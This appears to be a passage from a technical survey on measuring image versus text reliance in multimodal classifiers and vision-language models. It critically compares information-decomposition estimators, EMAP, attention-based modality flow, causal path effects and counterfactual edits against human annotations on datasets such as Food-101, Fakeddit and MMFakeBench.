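LSMI estimated an average synergy of 0.691 nats on exclusive-or inputs with a little noise added, against a true value of 0.693 nats (1 bit). On a mixture of two logic rules, it gave 0.336 for unique information and 0.347 for synergy, where both should be 0.347. BATCH gave 0.257 and 0.381. LSMI is also much faster, because the computation it needs does not grow with the number of labels. On Food-101 it took 8 minutes, while BATCH took almost 17 hours.

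On Kinetics-Sounds, the category averages look sensible. Playing the organ and playing the bagpipes, which are easy to both see and hear, had the highest redundancy. Shovelling snow was among the categories with the highest visual uniqueness, blowing the nose was among those with the highest audio uniqueness, and ripping paper was among those with the highest synergy.

The results for single samples are harder to interpret. One Food-101 sample has no usable image, and its text names the dish. LSMI gives a redundancy r of −1.5, 6.1 for the text's unique information, and 0 for both the image's unique information and synergy. The total is 4.6, the most that any input can provide about 101 equally common labels. The large text value correctly shows that the answer came from the text. But the negative redundancy reflects an error that the text did not share, since the image classifier alone gave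 the right dish a probability of about 0.2%, below the 1% expected by chance.

More seriously, the rule in step 4 can force a modality's unique information to be 0. If one modality has the lower surprise both before and after the label is known, both minimums come from that modality, so r equals its entire pointwise value and its unique information is 0. The same modality's unique information averaged 0.000 in all nine models that Yang and colleagues compared on Kinetics-Sounds.

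The units of the features can change which modality has the lower surprise. Multiplying 512 image features by 10 raises the image's surprise by more than 1,000 nats without changing how much information the image carries about the label. If the text in the Food-101 sample had the lower surprise, the same classifier outputs would give r = 4.6, image uniqueness of −6.1 and synergy of 6.1. The sample would then appear both redundant and synergistic, although the text alone is enough to classify it. The logic and Gaussian tests could not reveal this problem because their two inputs have similar scales.

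Wrong labels can produce extreme values. When Yang and colleagues corrupted the label of one sample, its redundancy fell from 4.6 to −13.7. The total information was −13.806, which is exactly the value for a new label with a probability of 10⁻⁸ when there are 101 labels. Its size therefore probably reflects a lower limit on probabilities in the software.

*Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (Ryan, Ip and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar estimator to Hateful Memes. On the training set it gave 0.347 for the image's unique information, 0.055 for redundancy, −0.013 for the text's unique information and 0.000 for synergy. The zero synergy is surprising because the dataset includes benign confounders precisely so that classifiers have to combine the two modalities. However, the estimator relies on small networks trained on image and text embeddings, so this result may only mean that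 the networks did not learn to combine the modalities. The image's unique information was half as large on the test set, so part of the training figure is probably due to memorisation.

The captioning experiment by Ryan and colleagues is more encouraging. They added image descriptions written by a VLM to the text, which raised redundancy in the training set from 0.055 to 0.232 and lowered the image's unique information from 0.347 to 0.171. Adding random text raised redundancy only to 0.068. The estimates therefore changed in the right direction when information from the image was also included in the text.

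### Two measures based on a model's features

Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, take the text, image and output embeddings from inside a VLM and sort each kind into clusters. They then solve the same optimisation problem as CVX with a faster method that alternates between two simple updates. The text's contribution is its share of the unique information:

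text share = U₂ / (U₁ + U₂)

The score does not include redundancy or synergy, which are estimated separately. For the copy and exclusive-or datasets the formula gives 0/0, so the score is undefined in the two situations that PID was meant to distinguish.

On VQA, the text share was between 54% and 61% for four VLMs. Parcalabescu and Frank's Shapley method gave 85% to 97% for other VLMs, but the two methods measure different things. More worryingly, replacing the text with meaningless Lorem Ipsum lowered its average share only from 57.4% to 52.3%.

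The method produces totals for a layer or a dataset, but Amit and colleagues also report values for single questions. For "Who is wearing the dress?", they report unique information of 0.277 for the text and 0.857 for the image. The formula gives a text share of 24% for these values, but they report 57%.

Gao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Reinforcing Against Multi-Modal Representation Bias*, score samples during training. Their target is the model's fused features, which combine both modalities, so the score describes the model. They scale mutual information to lie between 0 and 1, and for two modalities the image's contribution is

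p(y from fused) × I(fused; image) + p(y from text) × [I(fused; text) − I(fused; text | image)]

Here p(y from fused) and p(y from text) are the probabilities of the right label predicted from the fused features and from the text. Apart from the scaling, the bracketed part equals R − S, with the fused features in place of the label. The score therefore rises with redundancy and falls with synergy. If the fused feature equals the label, each modality gets a contribution of 2 in the copy dataset and −0.5 in the exclusive-or dataset. The −0.5 is outside the range of 0 to 2 that Gao and colleagues state.

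The score can still be useful in training. The full method, which uses it to weight the modalities, resample data and define two extra losses, reached 93.4% on Food-101, compared with 82.4% for a model that joins the features. Without the two losses, it reached 88.5%. These results support the training method but don't show that the score measures contributions correctly. Gao and colleagues also warn that continuous data require grouping or density estimation, and that these choices may affect the results.

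### EMAP: removing the interaction from a model's outputs

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, use a method called empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP), which finds the additive classifier closest to a trained model and compares the two sets of predictions. An additive classifier sums a text score and an image score, each of which can be an arbitrarily complex function of its modality. EMAP does not require estimating information.

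For a dataset of N image-text pairs, run the model on all N² combinations. Then, for each original pair,

EMAP(text, image) = average output for this text over all images + average output for this image over all texts − average output over all combinations

The first two averages both include the model's overall average, so the formula subtracts it once. One equation in the paper has a plus sign here, but the algorithm correctly subtracts. Hessel and Lee prove that the result is the only additive function that minimizes squared error over all N² combinations.

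Consider a classifier's margin towards "hateful" for the four memes about smell:

| | Skunk | Roses |
|---|---|---|
| "love the way you smell today" | 1 | −1 |
| "you smell nothing like this" | −1 | 1 |

Each row, each column and the whole table average 0, so EMAP replaces all four outputs with 0. The outputs then carry no information about these memes.

Now suppose the outputs are 2 and 0 in the first row and 0 and −2 in the second. The rows average 1 and −1, as do the columns, and the overall average is 0. The projection gives 1 + 1 = 2, 1 − 1 = 0, −1 + 1 = 0 and −1 − 1 = −2, so it reproduces the outputs exactly.

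The AND rule has 0.5 bits of synergy, but an additive classifier can still solve it. If a classifier's outputs are −1, −1, −1 and 1, EMAP changes them to −1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, which leaves all four predictions the same. With one bit per modality, an additive classifier can solve all 16 possible rules except exclusive-or and its opposite. A task can therefore have synergy in the PID sense without requiring a classifier to model an interaction between the modalities.

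EMAP lowered accuracy, as it should, on tasks that require a model to combine its two inputs. On a synthetic task that required multiplying the inputs, a neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to chance. LXMERT's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA, both benchmarks of balanced questions about images.

Hessel and Lee then tested seven tasks on social media posts, such as predicting the sentiment of a tweet or the popularity of a Reddit post. On six of them, the projection made almost no difference to performance. In one sentiment task, a model that could use interactions reached 80.9%, against 76.1% for a linear one, but its projection reached 80.7% without interactions. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from something other than interactions, so beating a simpler model does not prove that a model combines its modalities.

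If the projection changes a sample's predicted label, the interaction between text and image decided that prediction. Hessel and Lee recommend caution with this test, because retraining a model can change more labels than the projection does. On the one task where the projection hurt performance, classifying how a tweet's text relates to its image, it changed 14.5% of the predictions, while retraining the same model with a different random seed changed 24.5%.

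A sample's projection also depends on the rest of the dataset. If every picture in the dataset came with the caption "love the way you smell today", EMAP would reproduce the model's outputs exactly, and the skunk meme would show no interaction. Like InterSHAP, EMAP isolates the part of an output that the two modalities produce together, but it shares permutation's reliance on many pairings that would never occur. The number of runs grows with the square of the number of pairs, so for large datasets Hessel and Lee suggest repeatedly sampling about 500 pairs, which takes 250,000 runs each time.

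### What the estimates depend on

Different definitions of redundancy can divide the same information differently. Liang and colleagues compared their definition with three earlier ones and found that the earlier ones could give values that were too high, too low or negative. Even with a single definition, the result depends on how one describes the inputs. Liang and colleagues took points in a plane from two overlapping groups and used the two coordinates as the modalities. The total information was the same whether the coordinates were horizontal and vertical or an angle and a distance, but the estimates included redundancy in the first case and redundancy was 0 in the second.

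High-dimensional data make the estimates less accurate. In one of Liang and colleagues' synthetic datasets, the label depended only on the combination of two hidden 50-dimensional vectors, so all 0.56 bits should have been synergy. CVX estimated 0.14 bits of synergy and 0.07 of redundancy, and BATCH estimated 0.15 and 0.11. Both estimated more synergy than anything else but missed most of it. *GeoPID* (2026) uses the rank of a model's feature matrices, which measures how many independent directions the features contain, so it doesn't need to assume a distribution.

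Estimates for real datasets vary even more. For the humour dataset UR-FUNNY, Liang and colleagues estimated a synergy of 0.08, Yang and colleagues 0.24, and Ryan and colleagues 0.004. Differences in units (bits or nats) explain a factor of at most 1.44 between these estimates.

Like most methods meant to describe the data, these estimates depend on a model. Yang and colleagues trained transformers on Kinetics-Sounds that differed only in how early they combined sound and video. Total information stayed at 3.42, but synergy fell from 1.45 when the network combined the modalities at the input to 0.18 when it combined them after four layers, while redundancy rose from 1.24 to 2.34. The videos and labels were identical, so calling a single clip "synergistic" may describe the network's design more than the clip itself.

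Conversely, a sample may contain visual evidence that models do not use. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng et al., 2026) gives the example of a question about the colour of a sidewalk. The picture shows the answer, but the question and answer options alone strongly favour "gray". The paper's method starts from LSMI's estimate for each question and adjusts it according to how a group of VLMs answers with the image, the text, both or neither. If the LSMI estimate is spread almost evenly over the four kinds of information, the method gives it little weight and relies mostly on the VLMs' answers.

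## Tracing attention and causal paths to the output

Removal, Shapley values and information estimates compare a model's outputs or predictions without examining its internals. Attention can be read from a single run because it measures how strongly the answer draws on each part of the input. Lin and colleagues label each post as uni-image, uni-text or modality-balanced in three ways, using attention, Shapley values and causal paths, and then take a majority vote.

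### Attention and gradients

Most VLMs are transformers, networks that pass a sequence of tokens through a stack of layers. In each layer, every token collects information from other tokens. What token i collects is a weighted sum over the tokens j:

Σⱼ a(i, j) × content of token j

The attention weights a(i, j) are nonnegative and sum to 1 for each token i. A layer usually has several heads, each with its own set of weights, and adds their outputs to the token's existing representation. The model computes its answer from the last token, so the attention from that token shows where the answer's information came from in a given layer.

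An attention weight alone doesn't show whether the attended information mattered. The gradient ∂L/∂a(i, j) measures how quickly the loss changes when the weight changes a little, and multiplying the weight by its gradient gives a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. A token with a weight of 0.02 and a gradient of 5 scores 0.10, so by this estimate it matters more than a token with a weight of 0.40 and a gradient of 0.1, which scores 0.04. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant as the weight falls to zero, which is rarely exactly true.

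### Modality flow

Lin and colleagues call their attention measure modality flow. They fine-tune MiniCPM-V 2.6, a VLM with about 8 billion parameters, to detect misinformation. For each token j they then multiply the last token's attention to j by its gradient, add up the results over the heads of the last layer, and take the absolute value, s(j). The image's flow is its share of the total:

image flow = Σ s(image tokens) / (Σ s(image tokens) + Σ s(text tokens))

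The text flow is the remainder. A post counts as modality-balanced if its image and text flows differ by less than 0.25, which means an image flow between 37.5% and 62.5%.

The correct label barely affects the modality flow result. When a model in effect chooses between two answers, switching the label in the loss multiplies every gradient by the same factor, which the division then removes. Unlike Lin and colleagues' Shapley label, modality flow can therefore treat a caption that decides the output the same way whether the output is right (case A) or wrong (case E).

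The two flows are almost never exactly equal, so the measure needs a threshold. The first author labelled 20 posts from Fakeddit and MMFakeBench, tried thresholds from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.05, and kept 0.25 because it agreed best with those labels. With only 20 posts, a single disagreement changes the accuracy by 5 percentage points, so this is weak evidence that 0.25 is better than nearby values. On Fakeddit, the majority vote did not change between thresholds of 0.15 and 0.30. On MMFakeBench, raising the threshold from 0.15 to 0.25 reduced the share of posts the vote labelled uni-image from 11% to 4%.

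### Sum, average or maximum

Modality flow adds up the scores of all tokens in a modality. Lin and colleagues also tried taking the average or the maximum, with very different results:

| Dataset | Method | Uni-image | Modality-balanced | Uni-text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakeddit | Sum | 13% | 52% | 35% |
| | Maximum | 9% | 23% | 68% |
| | Average | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| MMFakeBench | Sum | 4% | 67% | 29% |
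| | Maximum | 3% | 33% | 64% |
| | Average | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The main cause is the difference in token count. In Lin and colleagues' example, a small picture becomes 64 tokens, while a caption typically has fewer than ten. Suppose the caption has 8 tokens and the two modalities have equal sums. The average text token then scores eight times as much as the average image token, so the text's share is 89% and the post is classified as uni-text. For the post to count as balanced under the average, the image's sum would have to be about 5 to 13 times as large as the text's.

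Lin and colleagues reject the average because most image tokens show background, which lowers the image's average. They suspect that the maximum favours text because their VLM combines a large language model with a much smaller image encoder. But the sum, like MM-SHAP, adds absolute values, so dividing the same picture into more tokens could increase the image's share.

### Attention per token

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, compare attention per token without using gradients:

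dominance index = (attention to text / number of text tokens) / (attention to image / number of image tokens)

An index above 1 means that the average text token gets more attention than the average image token. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with pictures, the index was 33 in the last two layers, even though the image tokens received 54.4% of the attention. There were about 3,584 image tokens and only 119 text tokens, so splitting attention equally between image and text would have given an index of about 30.

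To test the effect of token counts, Wu and colleagues repeated the non-text tokens, without adding information, in GraphGPT, a model that takes a graph (a network of linked items) together with text. With ten copies of the graph tokens, the index rose from 0.20 to 1.35, which switched the apparent dominance from graph to text. This happened even though, according to the published figures, the graph's share of all attention rose from 14% to roughly a fifth.

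Removing tokens has the opposite effect. When Wu and colleagues dropped 90% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens, the index fell from 15.6 to about 3.5, whether they dropped them at random or kept the most informative ones. Accuracy was 33.2% with all tokens, 30.3% after random dropping and 33.7% after informed selection, so a lower index doesn't show that a model makes better use of its images.

*Diagnosing the Curse* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the scaling paradox. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples its tokens, so going from 112 to 896 pixels per side multiplies them by 64. If total attention to text and to image stayed the same, the index would also grow 64-fold. The paper's alternative, Depth-wise Stratified Modality Dominance (DSMD), groups inputs by token count and analyses attention within each group, so large images are not compared with small ones. On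 Qwen2.5-VL at resolutions across this range, DSMD removed the false rise in text dominance and levelled off where higher resolution stopped helping. Grouping makes the comparisons fairer, but it doesn't by itself determine which value should count as balanced.

### Which layer to read

Whether a model appears to rely on text or on image also depends on the layer. When LLaVA-1.5-7B answered MMMU-Pro questions, Wu and colleagues found that image tokens received 82.5% of the attention in the first two layers, 40.5% in the middle two and 28.4% in the last two. With a threshold of 0.25 on the difference between the image and text shares, the model would be classed as image-dominant in the first layers, balanced in the middle and text-dominant in the last.

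Lin and colleagues use only the last layer, on the grounds that early layers gather information and late layers use it to predict. By then, however, the text tokens may already contain information from the image. Liu and Wu (2026) found that in LLaVA-1.5 the attention from text to image tokens falls from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.07 by layer 4 and about 0.04 after layer 18. In the skunk meme, the token for "smell" could pick up information about the skunk in the first few layers. If the last token then attends to "smell", modality flow counts this as text. Last-layer attention also leaves out the information that the last token itself collected in earlier layers.

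DSMD covers more of the network by combining layers. Its accuracy-based weights are meant to identify the layers behind correct predictions, so it may be less suitable for wrong ones, such as case E.

### Is attention importance?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether highly attended words determine a text classifier's output. In one example, a network gave a negative film review a score of 0.01, with most of its attention on "waste". When they changed the weights to move the attention to "was", the score stayed at 0.01. Across their datasets, the rank correlation between attention and the effect of leaving a word out was between 0.05 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

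The correlations were higher for a simpler network that processed each word separately before applying attention. Against gradient-based importance, they were 0.48 to 0.84, compared with 0.08 to 0.47 for the network that mixed the words first. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) also found that attention identified the decisive inputs less well after such mixing. Attention may therefore be a poor guide to which inputs matter in VLMs, whose layers mix tokens dozens of times.

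According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), a reply defending attention, titled "Attention is not not Explanation", found that artificially constructed weights do not perform as reliably as learned ones, so the learned weights may still be informative. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) found that attention can learn which inputs are important but fails to track them when the scores are close, which is also when the line between "balanced" and "biased" matters most.

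Parcalabescu and Frank argue that attention, though sometimes informative, is unsuitable for a modality score, and they propose MM-SHAP instead. A token with a low attention weight can still have a large effect on the output, which they compare to a pinch of salt in a dish. Attention also has no sign, so it cannot show that a word counted against the answer. A transformer has attention within the text, within the image and in both directions between them, spread over many heads and layers, and there is no obvious way to combine these into one number.

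Modality flow avoids some of these problems. The gradient accounts for tokens that receive little attention but strongly affect the output, and looking only at the last token removes the need to combine different kinds of attention. But the absolute value discards the sign, and the mixing in earlier layers remains. The choice of method also affects the labels. Lin and colleagues replaced the attention scores with LIME, which perturbs the input and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. The share of posts that the majority vote labelled as leaning towards one modality dropped from 22% to 8% on Fakeddit, but only from 20% to 18% on MMFakeBench.

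Wu and colleagues compared attention with the effect of removing images. They sorted MMMU-Pro questions into five equal groups by LLaVA-1.5-7B's dominance index, then removed the images. Accuracy rose from 15% to 20% in the group with the lowest index and fell from 30% to 10% in the group with the highest, where text appeared most dominant. They conclude that the model neglects images most when it needs them most. A simpler reading is that the model relied heavily on the images in the highest group and the index did not reflect this. LLaVA uses 576 tokens for every image, so if the total attention to text and to the image stays the same, a shorter question has a higher index. Short questions may also depend more on the image. This experiment covered only one model and one benchmark, and Wu and colleagues describe their index as a diagnostic of attention, not a causal measure of importance.

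### Causal paths

Lin and colleagues' third label comes from what they call the modality causal effect. MiniCPM-V 2.6 first draws a box around the main object in the picture, the core entity, and everything outside it counts as context. Llama3-8B-Instruct, a language model, then lists the core words of the text, which leaves the other words as a fourth part. Lin and colleagues assume that these parts can reach the output in six ways:

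| Path | Label |
|---|---|
| Context → output | Uni-image |
| Core entity → output | Uni-image |
| Core words → output | Uni-text |
| Other words → output | Uni-text |
| Core entity → fusion → output | Modality-balanced |
| Core words → fusion → output | Modality-balanced |

The post gets the label of the path with the largest effect. To separate a direct path from one through fusion, the method uses counterfactual reasoning, which compares the actual output with what it would have been under different conditions. Let w be the core words and f the result of fusion, and let w* and f* be their reference values, meaning the values when the input is missing. If O(w, f) is the output, then

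total effect = O(w, f) − O(w*, f*)

natural direct effect = O(w, f*) − O(w*, f*)

total indirect effect = O(w, f) − O(w, f*)

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. The term O(w, f*) describes a situation that cannot occur naturally, in which the words reach the output directly while fusion behaves as if they were missing.

The three detectors behind the Shapley label also supply the numbers here. The image-only model scores the context and the core entity, the text-only model scores the two groups of words, and the image-text model scores the fusion. The output is

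O = tanh(context) + tanh(entity) + fusion + tanh(core words) + tanh(other words)

Each name stands for a logit, and tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. Because the formula is a sum, each path's effect is the change in its own term.

Suppose a post pairs a doctored photograph with a fairly ordinary caption, and the detectors give these logits for "fake". The reference for fusion is the image-text model's logit for a blank image and placeholder text, so both paths through fusion have the same effect.

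| Part | Logit | Reference logit | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 0.2 | 0 | tanh(0.2) = 0.20 |
| Core entity | 1.5 | 0 | tanh(1.5) = 0.91 |
| Core words | 0.4 | 0 | tanh(0.4) = 0.38 |
| Other words | −0.1 | 0 | tanh(−0.1) = −0.10 |
| Fusion | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.60 |

The core words have a direct effect of 0.38 and an indirect effect of 0.60, for a total of 0.98. The largest single-path effect is the core entity's 0.91, so the post is uni-image. The example uses the logit for "fake" because the post is fake. For a genuine post, most of these effects could be negative, so comparing them would require using the logit for "real" or ignoring the signs.

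### What the causal label assumes

The fusion formula can decide the label. With a reference logit of 0, the effect of a direct path cannot exceed 1, while the effect of the path through fusion has no limit. If the fusion logit in the example were 1.3, its effect would be 1.2, and the post would be balanced even if the entity had a logit of 10. A confident image-text detector therefore makes posts more likely to be labelled "balanced". Lin and colleagues take the formula from *Causal Intervention and Counterfactual Reasoning for Multi-modal Fake News Detection* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023) because it performed best there, but good performance at detecting fake news doesn't show that the formula measures reliance correctly.

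The measured effects depend just as much on the reference inputs. Lin and colleagues use zeros for a missing image, but a detector trained on photographs might well treat a blank image as evidence that a post is fake. If it gave the blank image a logit of 1 for "fake", the core entity's effect would drop from 0.91 to 0.14, and the same post would be classified as balanced.

Extraction models also differ in how they divide the post. When Lin and colleagues replaced MiniCPM-V with another VLM, Ovis1.6, the share of MMFakeBench posts that the majority vote labelled uni-image rose from 4% to 9%. On Fakeddit it rose from 10% to 13%.

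The most doubtful assumption is that any effect passing through the image-text detector reflects the use of both modalities. A detector that had learnt to ignore images would still give an impossible headline a high fusion logit, and the method would then label the post balanced. The paths also don't trace signals inside a single network, since the three detectors are separate models and Lin and colleagues specified the graph that connects them.

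*Multimodal Sentiment Analysis Based on Causal Reasoning* (2024) uses the same subtraction to change predictions instead of labelling samples. It subtracts the direct effects of text alone and image alone from the total effect, and predicts the sentiment from the remainder. This can remove a shortcut, but it may also discard good evidence when strongly positive words are enough to determine the sentiment.

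### Edits that change the label

Hasić and colleagues' method, counterfactual modality attribution (August 2026), looks for a small edit to the input that changes the classifier's label. Unlike blanking out a modality, this aims to produce another plausible image or text. It then measures how much of the change comes from each modality, in five steps:

1. Propose edits with two diffusion models, which learn to rebuild corrupted data. One adds noise to all or part of the image and removes it again, which produces a slightly different image. The other masks lines or sentences of the text and fills the gaps with units from the training texts.
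2. Use the classifier's probabilities to steer the search towards edits that make the original label less likely. The search may change the image, the text or both.
3. Accept an edit only if the label changes and the new label survives several rounds of adding noise to the edited image and removing it. This guards against changes that depend on fragile pixel patterns.
4. Run the classifier on the four combinations of original and edited image with original and edited text.
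5. Split the difference in output into an image effect, a text effect and an interaction, and average over the accepted edits that are kept.

The output v is the log-odds of the original label, log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the predicted probability of that label. The three effects follow the InterSHAP formulas, with edited inputs in place of masked ones, so the image effect is v(original image, edited text) − v(edited image, edited text).

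The method explains the label the classifier chose, right or wrong, so it can handle case E. If no edit passes the test, the method uses the candidate edit that lowered the log-odds most and flags the search as unsuccessful.

The result depends on which edit the search finds. Suppose a classifier gives "hateful" a log-odds of 3 for the skunk with "love the way you smell today", and −3 for every other combination below. Three different edits all change the label to "harmless":

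| Edit | Image effect | Text effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skunk becomes roses | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Caption becomes "lovely weather today" | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Both changes | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The meme and the classifier are the same in all three rows, but the method attributes the prediction entirely to the image, entirely to the text or entirely to their interaction. InterSHAP would give this prediction an interaction of 100%. Ranking accepted edits by closeness to the original probably favours changing only one modality, which hides the interaction. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend on how the search proposes and selects edits. They also note that the classifier guides both the proposal and the selection of text edits but only the selection of image edits, which can affect the edits the search finds.

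Unlike a plain score, the edit shows what the classifier responded to. In one test, a classifier labelled an image of a 7 as a 0 because of a small marker in the corner. Removing the marker changed the label to 7, while editing only the text left it at 0. The method also identified the dominant modality for every input to two classifiers that Hasić and colleagues trained to depend on one modality, but so did InterSHAP.

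The method needs only label probabilities, so it also works on commercial models that provide them. Hasić and colleagues applied it to Qwen3.8 Omni Flash on 47 dermatology cases, each with a photograph, a description and five possible answers. The text's average share rose from 29.8% for the shortest descriptions to 52.7% for the longest, while the image's fell from 41.8% to 16.1%. They interpret this as greater reliance on text when it contains more information. The shift may also occur because longer descriptions give the search more sentences to edit.

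An edit that changes the label can be medically meaningless even if the edited input looks similar to the original. The search takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics card, so the method is better suited to auditing selected predictions than to checking every prediction as it is made.

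## How well per-sample labels match human judgement and known biases

Shapley values, modality flow and causal effects often give the same post different labels, especially when one of them indicates a bias. To test how far the labels can be trusted, Lin and colleagues compared them with human judgement. Other researchers have trained classifiers to depend on one modality, so that they know the correct label in advance.

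### Three measures and a vote against three annotators

Lin and colleagues drew 300 posts at random from Fakeddit and 300 from MMFakeBench. Three computer science graduate students looked at each post's picture and caption together and rated from 0 to 5 how far the image alone allows a prediction, how far the text alone does, and how far the two together allow a prediction that neither would allow alone. The type with the highest average rating became the post's label. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement, was between 0.80 and 0.88 for each rating on each dataset.

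The table compares the automatic labels with the human labels. The last row shows the score for labelling every post "modality-balanced", which the annotators chose for about three quarters of the posts.

| Source of the labels | Fakeddit accuracy (%) | Fakeddit macro F1 (%) | MMFakeBench accuracy (%) | MMFakeBench macro F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 71.67 | 43.40 | 48.67 | 47.98 |
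| Modality flow | 65.67 | 54.51 | 50.33 | 27.85 |
| Causal effect | 64.67 | 46.51 | 68.33 | 54.89 |
| Majority vote of the three | 79.33 | 64.75 | 83.33 | 68.44 |
| Always "balanced" | 75.00 | 28.57 | 73.67 | 28.28 |

On both datasets, each measure on its own and every pair of measures is less accurate than the constant answer. The best pair reached 74.33% on Fakeddit and 73.33% on MMFakeBench. On macro F1, which gives the rare labels as much weight as the common one, five of the six single-measure results beat the constant answer. The exception is modality flow on MMFakeBench, where the annotators agreed with none of its uni-image labels and only one in eight of its uni-text labels.

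The vote of all three measures is more accurate than the constant answer, but only slightly on Fakeddit. The published percentages imply that the two gave different labels to 65 Fakeddit posts, with the vote right on 37, the constant answer on 24, and neither on 4. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight. On MMFakeBench, the vote was right on 45 of 61 such posts, which is very unlikely to be chance.

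Some of the vote's accuracy also comes from its tie-breaking rule. When the three measures give three different labels, the post gets whichever label is most common, so these posts usually become "balanced". Lin and colleagues also tried weighting each measure's vote by how well it had done on its own. This reached 76.33% on Fakeddit and 75.00% on MMFakeBench, barely above the accuracy of always giving the same label.

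Lin and colleagues suggest cleaning a benchmark by keeping only the posts that the vote labels balanced. This would help somewhat. On both datasets, annotators judged about 86% of those posts to be balanced, compared with about 74–75% of all posts.

The vote is less useful for finding biased posts. On Fakeddit, annotators gave the same label to 57% of the posts the vote labelled uni-image or uni-text, and the vote found only about half of the posts they considered biased. On MMFakeBench, it found 36 of about 41 uni-text posts but only 9 of about 38 uni-image ones. According to Lin and colleagues' error analysis, the vote tends to mislabel posts as balanced when their edited or AI-generated pictures look seamless but show something false.

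### Exchanging one detector

Lin and colleagues then replaced one of the three detectors at a time. The second and third columns give the vote's accuracy against the annotators. The last two give the accuracy of the old and new detectors at spotting misinformation.

| Replaced detector | Vote on Fakeddit (%) | Vote on MMFakeBench (%) | Detector on Fakeddit (%) | Detector on MMFakeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
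| None | 79.33 | 83.33 | – | – |
| Image-only | 68.33 | 71.67 | 79.9 → 88.0 | 74.3 → 80.8 |
| Image-text | 76.67 | 60.00 | 92.4 → 93.4 | 81.0 → 83.8 |
| Text-only | 74.67 | 63.00 | 89.2 → 88.7 | 86.0 → 75.5 |

The vote was less accurate than the constant answer after five of the six detector replacements. The new image-only and image-text detectors were more accurate than the old ones on both datasets, so weaker detectors can't explain this. The vote's accuracy was lowest, at 60.00%, when a better image-text detector replaced the old one. That replacement left the accuracy of the Shapley label unchanged but lowered that of the causal label from 68.33% to 44.00%. The causal method puts no upper limit on the effect of fusion, so a change in the scale of one detector's outputs could cause such a drop.

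With three detectors of each type on Fakeddit, the vote scored 73.33%. Lin and colleagues consider this an improvement in robustness because it is above the worst result for a single replacement, but it is still below the score from always giving the same answer.

Large models made the problem clearer. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned MiniCPM-V 2.6 as the image-only and image-text detectors and Llama3-8B as the text-only detector, and all three reached 100% accuracy on the MMFakeBench validation set. The Shapley method then labelled all 300 posts balanced and scored 73.67%, the same as always answering "balanced". Either modality was enough for the models (case C), but the annotators had judged that most of these posts need both (case D). The Shapley labels therefore matched the human labels on 221 posts even though the models and the annotators had reached opposite conclusions about them.

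### What a human label can confirm

An annotator judges whether a post can be decided from one modality. This suits Lin and colleagues' main purpose, cleaning a benchmark, but it does not show which modality a classifier used. In case E, a doctored picture has a plausible caption that misleads the classifier. An annotator who spots the doctoring would label the post uni-image. A measure that correctly reports the classifier's reliance on the caption would label it uni-text and be marked wrong. The Shapley label, which follows correct answers instead of reliance, would be marked right.

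Lin and colleagues also tested the labels by masking part of the input to HAMMER, an image-text detector, and recording how far its accuracy fell on the posts that the vote had labelled as biased. On MMFakeBench, masking 60% of the text lowered accuracy by 28.6 points on uni-text posts and by 1.2 points on uni-image ones. Masking 60% of the image lowered it by 3.6 points on uni-image posts and by 6.1 on uni-text ones. On Fakeddit, masking the image lowered accuracy by about 5 points on both groups. These results suggest that HAMMER relies heavily on the text in uni-text posts, but that it doesn't rely on the image more in uni-image posts than in uni-text ones. The test is also partly circular, because HAMMER is one of the detectors that produced the labels.

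Human annotators can also disagree with each other. In *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), three annotators saw 50 samples from each of five datasets, together with the correct label, and rated redundancy, the uniqueness of each modality, and synergy from 0 to 5. Their agreement (alpha) was between 0.43 and 0.54, well below the 0.80 or more that Lin and colleagues report for very similar questions.

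The annotators disagreed most about sentiment, humour and sarcasm in videos. For these videos, agreement on synergy and on the uniqueness of language was slightly below chance, because people could not settle whether a joke was in the words alone or in the words together with the delivery. They disagreed about questions on pictures for a different reason. One annotator considered the image the unique source of the answer, since the question only identifies what to look for, while the other two chose synergy. Both readings are reasonable, so a measure's label could differ from the majority's here without being wrong.

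Liang and colleagues also tried showing different people the first modality, the second, or both, and asking them to answer from what they saw. This helps because someone who has seen both the skunk and the caption can't easily judge the caption as if the skunk were absent. Agreement was 0.53 and 0.73 for the two single modalities and 0.72 for both. For subjective tasks such as detecting sarcasm, they recommend showing the same person one modality and then the other, and calculating the types of information from the answers.

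Zhang and colleagues used separate groups of people on a much larger scale, with 1,000 questions each from ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench, three multiple-choice benchmarks with pictures. They kept only questions that at least two of three people could answer from the complete input. Five people then answered each question from the image and the answer options, and another five from the question and the options. A modality counted as sufficient if at least three of its five people answered correctly. This gives four labels: redundant when both modalities are sufficient, visual-dominant or textual-dominant when only one is, and synergistic when neither is. Unlike Lin and colleagues' labels, these separate C from D.

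| Method | Average accuracy | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among four labels | 0.250 | 0.239 |
| Sample-level information decomposition (LSMI) | 0.346 | 0.205 |
| Differences in model accuracy with and without each modality | 0.415 | 0.375 |
| M3IRT, a statistical model of VLMs' answers | 0.558 | 0.542 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 0.613 | 0.600 |

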